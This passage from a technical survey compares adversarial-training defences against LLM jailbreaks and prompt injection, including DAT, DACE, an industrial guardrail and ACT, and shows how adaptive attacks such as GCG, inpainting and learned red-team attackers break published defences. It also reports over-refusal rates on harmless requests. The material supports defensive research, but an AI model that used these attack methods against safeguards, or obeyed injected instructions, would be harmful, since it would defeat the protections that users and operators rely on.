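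WARDEN could have a similar problem. GCG follows the model's gradients, as PGD does. Zhang and colleagues ran standard attacks rather than attacks designed to get around the reweighting. The image results don't prove that WARDEN's gains would shrink in the same way, but they are a good reason to test for it.

### Giving weight to kinds of attack

WARDEN weights individual prompts. A developer could instead apply group DRO with each type of attack as a group, running all the attacks against the current model and giving the most damaging type more weight. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) proposed a similar method for image classifiers, because training against one type of attack can leave a model vulnerable to another. The method trains against the strongest of several types. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations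 with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) contrasts that approach with training on the average over all types.

Taking the maximum over each attack's average loss gives a different objective from taking it on each prompt. Suppose a suffix attack produces losses of 2.0 and 0.2 on two prompts, and a paraphrase attack produces 0.4 and 1.0. The average loss over all four cases is 0.9. Group DRO would focus on the suffix attack, which has the higher mean, 1.1. Taking the stronger attack on each prompt gives 1.5, the mean of 2.0 and 1.0. This per-prompt maximum is closest to the any-attack ASR, which requires only one attack to succeed on a prompt. It also includes the paraphrase attack's loss on the second prompt, while group DRO shifts weight away from that attack.

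Among language-model methods, MixAT uses several kinds of attack but mixes them in preset proportions. A natural next step would be to set those proportions from the current losses. This would take more compute, since every kind of attack has to run often enough to estimate its loss, and GCG takes a lot of compute even when it makes up only a tenth of the training attacks.

Neither way of weighting adds kinds of attack that are missing from training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks seen in training doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different ones. With CAT or CAPO as the base, for example, a translated request gets no weight if it lies outside the small region that the attack searches around each training prompt.

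## What does attacker-in-the-loop training miss?

An attacker in the training loop mainly protects a model against the kinds of attack its search can reach. A search that stays close to a fixed set of requests misses natural rewordings, such as putting the request in the past tense or another language. An attacker that learns to write its own prompts can search more widely, but it tends to settle on a few strategies that work.

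### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues trace the failures on reworded requests to one of two errors in adversarial training. Adversarial training tries to minimise the robust risk, the average of each prompt's loss under the worst allowed change (its robust loss). Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be this average over all harmful prompts in natural language, weighted by how common they are, and $R_{\text{emp}}$ the average over the training prompts. An imperfect search finds only a lower value, $R_{\text{found}}$. The total gap is then

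$$R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{found}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{search error}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the search finds an average loss of 0.3 on the training prompts, a perfect search would find 0.5, and the average loss over all natural prompts is 1.4. A better search near the same prompts can remove only 0.2 of the 1.1 gap between 0.3 and 1.4. The other 0.9 comes from prompts that the data doesn't cover.

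GCG suffixes mostly exploit the quirks of one model, so they often fail on others. A natural rewording that tends to precede harmful text can work on many models, because those models learned from much the same data. Hu and colleagues generated natural-looking attack prompts for Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models. These prompts succeeded there much more often than GCG or best-of-N prompts did.

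### Adding a generator to the attacker

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), reduces the coverage error by generating more training prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Such a model can start from a reply and produce varied prompts that might have led to it. DAT then applies continuous adversarial training (CAT) to those prompts:

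$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)}\right] + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $y$ is a harmful reply from a fixed set $D_{\text{harm}}$, $x$ is a generated prompt, $\delta$ is the change to its embeddings, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal. The logarithm combines CAT's toward and away losses. The last term keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

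Before training, Hu and colleagues used the generator to produce 1,000 prompts for each of 100 HarmBench behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the original model. During training, only the search over embeddings responds to changes in the model.

### The fidelity bound

Hu and colleagues prove that the risk on generated prompts, $R_{\text{diff}}$, is close to the risk on natural ones if the generator is accurate enough. They assume that the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that

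$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\, p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $q(\cdot\mid y)$ is the natural distribution of prompts that lead to the harmful reply $y$. Replacing one distribution with another changes the mean of such a loss by at most $2M$ times their total variation distance. Averaging over harmful replies gives

$$\left|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}\right| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

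With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. They can never differ by more than $2M = 10$, so the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and Hu and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon$. Keeping only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts also makes the training distribution differ from the one in the theorem.

The bound also covers only an average. Suppose the generator never produces a phrasing that makes up 0.1% of natural prompts. That might add only 0.001 to $\varepsilon$, but an attacker who knows the phrasing can use it in every prompt.

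### Results on Llama and Qwen

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 JailbreakBench requests. Their strongest attack, inpainting, uses prompts from a diffusion model. The any-attack ASR covers all five attacks in the table.

| Training for Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct request | Inpainting | Any-attack ASR | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
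| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no attacker | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT alone ends at 88% because it stops best-of-N but fails against inpainting. Generated prompts alone also end at 88%, because they protect fairly well against inpainting but leave the model vulnerable to best-of-N. DAT combines the two and reaches 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reaches 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

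DAT causes severe over-refusal. After DAT, Llama answered 46.4% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 66.0%, and Qwen answered 46.4%, down from 74.8%. On Llama, CAT answered the same share as DAT, so extra refusal can't explain why DAT's ASR was lower than CAT's. On Qwen, CAT answered 54.4%, so some of DAT's advantage there may come from extra refusal.

More varied prompts also helped. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed around 40%.

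The choice of prompts mattered too. Training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts left inpainting's success rate at 61%, worse than training on a single effective one. Choosing effective prompts resembles upweighting hard examples, but the prompts came from a pool that the generator had just enlarged. The least effective prompts failed even against an undefended model, so the comparison doesn't show that the hardest prompts are better than a random selection.

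### Does the test favour DAT?

DAT's training prompts and the inpainting attack come from the same method and kind of generator. The harmful requests come from different benchmarks, but the prompts may share a style that DAT has learned to recognise. Leaving inpainting out shows how much the any-attack ASR depends on it. Over the other four attacks, the any-attack ASR must lie between the highest of their success rates and their sum.

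| Any-attack ASR without inpainting | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 13–17% | 14–34% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4–10% | 5–7% |
| DAT | 8–18% | 5–8% |

Without inpainting, DAT beats CAT on Qwen but has no clear advantage over CAT on Llama or over MixAT on either model. The best independent evidence comes from PAIR, which used a different language model to write its prompts. PAIR succeeded less often against DAT than against CAT, at 8% versus 13% on Llama and 0% versus 14% on Qwen. MixAT did about as well as DAT or better, with PAIR succeeding 3% of the time on Llama and 2% on Qwen.

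Inpainting still reveals a real weakness in CAT, whose training prompts didn't cover such attacks. It is less certain that DAT closes the coverage error in general, because Hu and colleagues didn't test it on past-tense or translated requests, their main examples of the problem.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) ran inpainting on the same 100 requests with half as many attempts and a stricter harm threshold (a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5). Inpainting succeeded on about 16% of requests against CAT and 19% against LAT, compared with the 88% and 94% reported above. A version trained against each target reached about 55% and 51%. The study didn't test DAT.

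### Learned attackers narrow their range

A learned attacker isn't tied to the wording of the original requests, so it could in principle reduce the coverage error itself. But reinforcement learning often narrows the range of attacks the attacker tries. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models together and found that the attacker settled on a small set of framings. Two remedies that encourage more varied wording didn't solve this, because an attacker can vary its words and keep the same strategy.

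The resulting defender's rate of harmful answers fell from 23.7% to about 2% on WildGuardTest, a general safety benchmark, but only from 39.3% to between 24% and 26% on DAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks may explain the weak result on DAN.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the narrowing in three training runs. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests, and an embedding model measured how far apart the attacks on each request were. After 24 updates, the average distance was 61% to 63% of its starting value. The median success rate rose from 4% to 40% during the same training, so a rising success rate can hide a shrinking range of attacks.

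In a second study, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause. The likely mechanism is a loop:

1. The attacker writes 16 attacks on a request and earns a reward only for those that succeed.
2. Attacks similar to earlier successes work 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks similar to earlier failures.
3. The update makes the successful kinds more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.

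This reward doesn't favour a second strategy that works slightly less often. Training the defender as well delays the narrowing but doesn't prevent it. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 89% of its initial diversity against a defender that was also learning, and 50% against a fixed one. This qualifies the result from Self-RedTeam, where attacks stayed varied when both roles learned. Tava ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, and didn't test whether a different reward would prevent the narrowing.

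### Rewarding the attacker for covering a grid

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, reward the attacker for using different strategies. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 harm categories, such as privacy and elections, by 10 styles, such as role play and technical jargon. The attacker states which of the 120 cells each attack belongs to. An archive stores the successful attacks, and a new attack $x$ earns a coverage reward of

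$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{H(p_{A\cup\{x\}}) - H(p_A)}{\max_b\left[H(p_{A\cup\{x_b\}}) - H(p_A)\right]}\right)$$

where $p_A$ is the share of the archive in each cell, and $H$ is its entropy, which is highest when every cell has an equal share. The denominator is the largest gain that one attack in any cell $b$ could produce. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to it to avoid division by zero.)

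Suppose there are four cells, which hold 6, 2, 1 and 1 attacks. A new attack earns a coverage reward of 0 in the cell with six, about 0.40 in the cell with two, and 1 in either of the others. Unsuccessful attacks earn half the coverage reward, so the attacker earns some reward for exploring a cell before it has found an attack that works there.

The cells resemble the groups in group DRO, because people define both in advance, and training uses both to correct neglect. But group DRO can't give weight to a cell with no examples. In *DACE*, an empty cell carries the highest coverage reward, and the attacker writes new prompts to fill it.

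The coverage reward corrects for rarity but not difficulty, so it is closer to sampling groups equally than to group DRO. *DACE* addresses difficulty separately, through its archive of past attacks. Each defender update uses 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive, favouring archived attacks that still seem to work. If an attack has succeeded $s$ times and failed $f$ times, its estimated threat is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so older results lose influence. The scheme upweights hard examples in data that the attacker keeps supplying.

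Removing one part of the method at a time shows that the parts have different effects. Without the coverage reward, the attacker used only 34.7% of the cells. Without the archived attacks, it used 99.1%, but early attacks succeeded against the defender 3.4 times as often as with the full method. Yu and colleagues call this forgetting, because the defender loses its resistance to attacks it no longer trains on.

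In the last 15 training steps, the full method used 88.3% of the cells, compared with 45.8% for *MAGIC*, which trains an attacker and defender without a coverage reward. But its attacks were still unevenly spread. Their entropy was 3.46, equivalent to an even spread over about 32 cells, compared with 3.38 for *MAGIC*, equivalent to about 29. Much of the extra coverage therefore came from cells that the attacker rarely used. The archive was much more even, with an entropy equivalent to about 74 cells.

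The defender improved against attackers that weren't part of its training. The table shows HarmBench success rates and over-refusal for the original model, *MAGIC* and *DACE*, in that order.

| Model | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% / 11.3% / 10.3% | 44.4% / 25.3% / 17.8% | 94.0% / 94.5% / 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.7% / 22.8% / 7.5% | 31.9% / 21.9% / 12.5% | 93.6% / 88.8% / 92.0% |
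| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% / 13.4% / 2.2% | 37.2% / 20.9% / 7.2% | 90.8% / 93.2% / 89.4% |

*DACE* had little effect on XSTest, where DAT's over-refusal was severe. But the improvement over *MAGIC* may not all come from coverage, because the archived attacks also make each defender batch 50% larger. Yu and colleagues report single runs for these attacks.

*MAGIC*'s defender did well on some unfamiliar attacks despite its narrow attacker. Yu and colleagues quote the *MAGIC* paper's figures for Qwen2.5-7B, where the defender's ASR on the DAN jailbreaks was 4.3%, compared with 32.7% for the original model. This weakens the idea that narrow attacks explain the poor DAN result in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. *MAGIC*'s attacker did less well against unfamiliar models. After 300 training steps, it succeeded on 14% of requests against four models outside its training, down from 33% before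 training, while *DACE*'s attacker reached 68%.

The grid also misses attacks that spread a request over several turns, because its cells describe single prompts. When such an attack tried ten strategies per request, *DACE* lowered its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 94.9% to 79.1%. Someone has to notice a new kind of attack before adding it to the grid.

### A guardrail that learns from live attacks

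Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that gets new kinds of attack from outside the training loop. The security company Sangfor uses it to update a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters that screens customers' conversations with language models. Each update goes through five steps:

1. Staff collect a new attack technique from customer reports, red-team exercises and published research. For new harmful subjects, the system also flags clusters of conversations that lie far from the training data.
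2. Staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples.
3. Language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless.
4. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones.
5. It retrains the guardrail on the new and old examples together, and releases it if it passes tests on the new threat and on earlier ones.

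Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. A typical update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

Training on one threat didn't reliably protect against another. Ming and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score (out of 100), which falls when the guardrail misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones. The first guardrail scored 21.6 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. An update for a different threat raised the score only to 24.6, but an update with examples of this misinformation raised it to 99.0.

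Step 4 is a form of reweighting, and Ming and colleagues tested it separately on two threats.

| New examples used in training | F1, help with gambling | F1, role-play jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None (previous version) | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| All 4,000 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Hard ones only | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Hard ones, plus easy ones mostly from the label it handles worse | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Hard ones, plus easy ones mostly from the label it handles better | 98.6 | 98.4 |

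The new examples account for almost all of the improvement. Training on the best selection of them (2,740 for gambling and 2,235 for role play) worked about as well as training on all 4,000, so the main benefit of selection was needing less training data. Training on the hard examples alone was clearly worse. On an unfamiliar threat, the guardrail tends to make one kind of mistake, such as blocking nearly everything, so the hard examples mostly have the same label, and training on them alone can push the guardrail too far toward the opposite mistake.

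The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, and it depends on someone noticing each new threat. It failed once, on an attack in a low-resource language. Two attempts to retrain the guardrail fell short because the language models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, and Sangfor's security team had to take over.

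## How can a claim of worst-case robustness be tested?

The attack success rate (ASR) measured in a test with real attacks is only a lower bound on a model's worst-case vulnerability, because a better attack, or more attempts with the same one, might succeed more often. A low ASR is therefore good evidence about the worst case only if the test combines its attacks sensibly, uses enough requests and attempts, and includes attackers who adapt to the defence.

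### Different measures can pick different winners

Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ gets a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. Three common metrics each reduce the results for $n$ requests and $A$ attacks to one number.

| Measure | Formula | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | $\frac{1}{nA}\sum_i\sum_a s_{ia}$ | Picks an attack at random |
| Worst-group ASR, with attacks as groups | $\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ia}$ | Uses the best single attack on every request |
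| Any-attack ASR | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_a s_{ia}$ | Tries every attack on each request |

The mean ASR cannot exceed the worst-group ASR, which cannot exceed the any-attack ASR. But the three measures can rank defences differently, as in this invented example with four attacks.

| Defence | What the attacks do | Mean ASR | Worst-group ASR | Any-attack ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One attack breaks 40% of requests and the others break none | 10% | 40% | 40% |
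| B | Each attack breaks a different 15% of requests | 15% | 15% | 60% |
| C | Every attack breaks the same 30% of requests | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A developer who moved from defence A to defence B would cut the worst-group attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 15% but raise the any-attack ASR from 40% to 60%. Group DRO with attack types as groups tries to lower the worst group's loss, which is closest to the worst-group ASR.

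Such reversals also happen with real models. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training had a lower mean ASR than training on generated prompts without an attacker (23.8% against 29.6%), but a higher any-attack ASR (94% against 88%).

When the groups are languages or subjects, the worst-group ASR can show that a model is more vulnerable in one of them, which the other two measures miss because they average over all requests. A developer can combine the worst-group and any-attack ASR by computing the any-attack ASR for each language and reporting the highest.

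### Why MixAT scores 3% in one paper and 77% in another

Two published tests of MixAT, which trains on paraphrases and embedding attacks together, differ in almost every respect and produced very different results on Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues report a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 3.125%, and Hu and colleagues report an any-attack ASR of 77%.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
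|---|---|---|
| Model tested | A released MixAT model, exact version not given | The released version trained with some GCG |
| Requests | 40 from HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| Judge | Not named | StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Attacks | Direct request, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN, GCG | Direct request, PAIR, best-of-N, GCG, inpainting |
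| Mean ASR | 3.125% | 17.4% |
| Any-attack ASR | 12.5% | 77% |

The last two rows give the same measures for both papers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, only GCG succeeded, on 5 of the 40 requests, so the any-attack ASR is 12.5%. The average ASR across all four attacks is 3.125% because the other three never succeeded.

Most of the remaining gap comes from inpainting, the attack that takes its prompts from a diffusion model. Without it, Hu and colleagues' mean ASR would be 2.5%, slightly below the 3.125% in the other paper, and their any-attack ASR would be between 4% and 10%.

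Inpainting may not be the whole explanation. Its success rate depends on the judge and the number of attempts, and Hu and colleagues used about 1,000 inpainting prompts. Success rates against CAT and LAT were much lower in the stricter test, which allowed half as many attempts. Nobody has run inpainting on Zhang and colleagues' setup, so its effect there is unknown.

The two attacks that both papers used don't consistently favor one model either. Direct requests succeeded 0% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test and 1% in the other, while GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test and 4% in the other. The second model's extra training on GCG might explain its lower GCG rate, but so might differences in the judge or the requests, or chance.

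### What 40 requests can show

With 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for GCG's 5 successes runs from about 5% to 26%. For 4 in 100, it runs from about 2% to 10%. WARDEN's gain over this MixAT model is only three requests, since GCG succeeded on two instead of five.

A result of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

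$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 40 requests, this one-sided 95% bound is about 7%. It falls to about 3% for 100 requests, and a developer would need 299 requests with no successes to show that the rate is below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the benchmark's requests are a random sample of what attackers will ask, which they are not.

### What repeated attempts add

A small chance of success on each attempt can become near certainty. If every attempt on a request has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 500 is

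$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

A defence would have to get the chance per attempt down to 0.1% to bring this to about 39%.

Real models don't follow this formula exactly, because some requests are much easier to break than others. If 10% of requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average chance is also 1%, but 500 attempts would break only the vulnerable 10%.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave every attack in a category the same number of queries, so that an attack with many variants couldn't appear more effective just by having more chances. As a baseline, they sent 100 plain harmful requests the same number of times.

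| Attempts per request | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 4% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 9% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 9% | 11% |

Vicuna eventually answered nearly every request, while Llama 2 levelled off. If all requests had been equally vulnerable, Llama 2's rate of 4% after 5 attempts would have risen to about 48% after 80. The effect of more attempts therefore ranges from small to large depending on the model, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

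The number of replies sampled per prompt can change which model looks safer. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for 250 steps on 100 HarmBench requests and then sampled replies to the final prompt. With one reply, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 87% against Gemma and 79% against Llama.

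An attacker also needs little computation to sample extra replies. One step of GCG takes as much computation as about 92 sampled replies, and Beyer and colleagues found that moving computation from optimising prompts to sampling replies raised success rates by up to 37 points without increasing the total computation. A test that records one reply per optimised prompt therefore understates what an attacker could do with the same resources.

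### Attacks built for the defence

More attempts don't help much if the attack is out of date. Luo and Han tried three well-known jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. With five attempts per request, all three had an attack success rate of 0% against GPT-4o, compared with 7% for plain requests. A developer who tested only those jailbreaks would have missed the failures that plain requests exposed.

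An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, reports such attacks on 12 published defences. It describes a common loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, sees how the defended system responds and uses the results to improve the next attempt. The researchers ran this loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning and with a genetic search in which a language model suggests changes to the prompts. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

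Ten of the defences were tested on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model do something the user didn't ask for. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested on jailbreaks.

| Defence | How it works | ASR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known attacks | Succeeded in every case tested |
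| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 96% |
| RPO | Optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions that stress the user's task | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden second run of the model | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test question | Succeeded in every case tested |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Knowing the defence helped the attacker, but the search often succeeded without that knowledge. Against MELON, its success rate was 76% with no information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

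On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contest's human participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand, because an attack optimised against an automated judge may exploit the judge's errors without making the model misbehave.

The measured robustness of the Circuit Breakers defence depends heavily on the attack used. On the Llama-3-8B version, Beyer and colleagues measured a GCG success rate of 2% with one reply and 11% with 50. Hu and colleagues found 3% for GCG, 56% for best-of-N and 92% for inpainting. Nasr and colleagues' attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, reached 100%. The requests and judges differ between these papers, but a developer who had run only GCG would have thought the defence was strong.

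### What the broken defences imply for training

The results for the three defences trained on known attacks give reason to doubt reweighting, which also relies on stored attacks. But none of the three used group DRO or KL-DRO, so the study doesn't measure how much reweighting would have helped.

The evidence only partly supports attacker-in-the-loop training. Nasr and colleagues point to research on image classifiers, where training gave meaningful robustness only when it optimised attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack it had optimised. They did not test CAT, MixAT or DAT, but they did test Data Sentinel, which was fine-tuned to withstand a worst-case attacker. Their attack bypassed it every time. Training against an attacker is therefore not enough if the real attacker can search more widely.

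The study also doesn't show how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to break these defences. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, and tested only whether each defence could be broken. Some of their attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers couldn't see. A defence with an adaptive ASR of 95% might still stop most casual misuse, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for that purpose. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests followed different procedures.

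### A defence tested against retrained attackers

Some newer work includes adaptive attacks in its evaluation. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained an attacker from scratch against each combination of model and defence.

Their defence, activation consistency training (ACT), starts from about 100 pairs of prompts per model. Each pair has a plain harmful request $p$ and a jailbreak version $p'$ that worked on the undefended model. ACT trains the model to process the jailbreak as the original model processed the plain request:

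$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(p,p')}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_\theta(p')_{\ell,t} - h_{\theta_0}(p)_{\ell,t}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\theta_0}$ and $h_\theta$ are the activations of the original model and the model in training, $\ell$ runs over the layers, and $t$ runs over the last few tokens before the reply. Those tokens, usually about six, only mark where the user's message ends and the model's turn begins, so they are the same in both prompts. The idea resembles the variance penalty in Wu and colleagues' A-GCRT, which also trains a model to treat every form of a request alike. A second term uses harmless prompts to preserve the model's usefulness.

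ACT trains on a fixed dataset, with no attacker generating new prompts during training. Shah and colleagues compared it with BCT, which uses the same pairs but trains the model to write the reply it would have given to the plain request.

The attacker was a language model with 7 billion parameters. It practised on 15 harmful requests, using about 1,800 attack prompts, and then made 40 attempts on each of those requests and on each of 85 held-out requests. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for a fixed set of jailbreaks, the 15 practice requests and the 85 held-out requests, in that order.

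| Model | No defence, retrained attacker | ACT (fixed / practised / held-out) | BCT (fixed / practised / held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 4.5% / 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 18.4% / 20% / 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 2.4% / 0% / 14% | 51.0% / 60% / 31% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 11.2% / 47% / 30% | 14.3% / 53% / 58% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 1.0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 67% / 6% |

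With Phi-4-reasoning, BCT stopped every fixed jailbreak, but the retrained attacker succeeded on 10 of the 15 requests it had practised on. The columns are worth separating because its success rate over all 100 requests, about 15%, hides this weakness. The practised column is more worrying because a real attacker can practise on the one request they care about. It is also less precise, since the confidence interval for 0 successes in 15 goes up to 20%.

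These results are encouraging for fixed data, because ACT held up well on four of the five models. But the attacker was probably far from the worst case. On GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, the fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 4.5% of requests and the retrained attacker on only 1%, so an attacker who reused old prompts might have done better. Shah and colleagues also didn't test white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients.

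ACT did much worse against prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the success rate of one benchmark's fixed injections from 64.8% to 0.7%, but a retrained attacker with eight attempts still succeeded on 59.3% of new examples. ACT's jailbreak training also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 3 to 8 points.

### Bounds from above and below

The failure of an attack, however strong, doesn't prove that no successful prompt exists. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore look for both upper and lower bounds on robustness in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. If robustness is the share of requests that no allowed attack can break, any allowed attack gives an upper bound, and a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, gives a lower bound.

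To tighten the upper bound, Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG that attacks the complete defended system. They tested it on Llama-3-8B behind a filter that rejects improbable text. With 100 steps, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of 50 requests. The success rate fell to 8.0% when they optimised the attack against the model alone, and to 9.3% when they let the text split into tokens differently during the search and the final test. Small mistakes in an attack can therefore make a weak defence look more than 90% robust.

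With up to 500 steps, the full attack left four non-random defences with 0% to 2% robustness on three models. However, the judge only checked for refusal phrases, which can greatly exaggerate an attack's success, as Nguyen and colleagues found with translated requests.

The attack seemed to do much worse against defences that randomly alter the prompt, where measured robustness stayed between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues don't trust those figures, because the randomness makes it hard to identify which changes help the attack during the search. Reweighted image classifiers had a similar problem when they obscured the gradient used by the attack without removing the weakness.

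Randomness does make it possible to prove a lower bound. Suppose a safety detector gives each prompt a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). A smoothed detector masks each token with probability $\beta$, scores many masked copies and takes the average, $g(x)$. An attacker then replaces $d$ tokens of a harmful prompt $x$ to get $x'$. The argument has three steps:

1. With probability $\beta^d$, the masking hides all $d$ changed tokens.
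2. In those cases, the detector sees exactly what it would have seen with the original prompt, so its average score there is the same.
3. In all other cases, the score can drop by at most 1, so the attacker can lower the overall average by at most $1-\beta^d$:

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1-\beta^d)$$

If $g(x) = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.9$, changing five tokens leaves a score of at least 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector will always flag the prompt, whichever five tokens the attacker changes and whatever replaces them. Changing six tokens lowers the guaranteed score to 0.48, below the threshold. More masking would strengthen the guarantee, but with $\beta = 0.9$ the detector already receives only one token in ten and may no longer recognise a harmful request.

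Chen and colleagues got better certificates by replacing tokens with random ones instead of masking them. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, it covered an average of 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix.

These certificates apply to the detector, not the chat model's replies. Chen and colleagues could in principle use their method to certify the replies too, but they expect useful guarantees to be hard to obtain. The certified changes are also small compared with those in real jailbreaks. A typical GCG suffix has 20 tokens, and a paraphrase or translation can change nearly every token in the prompt.
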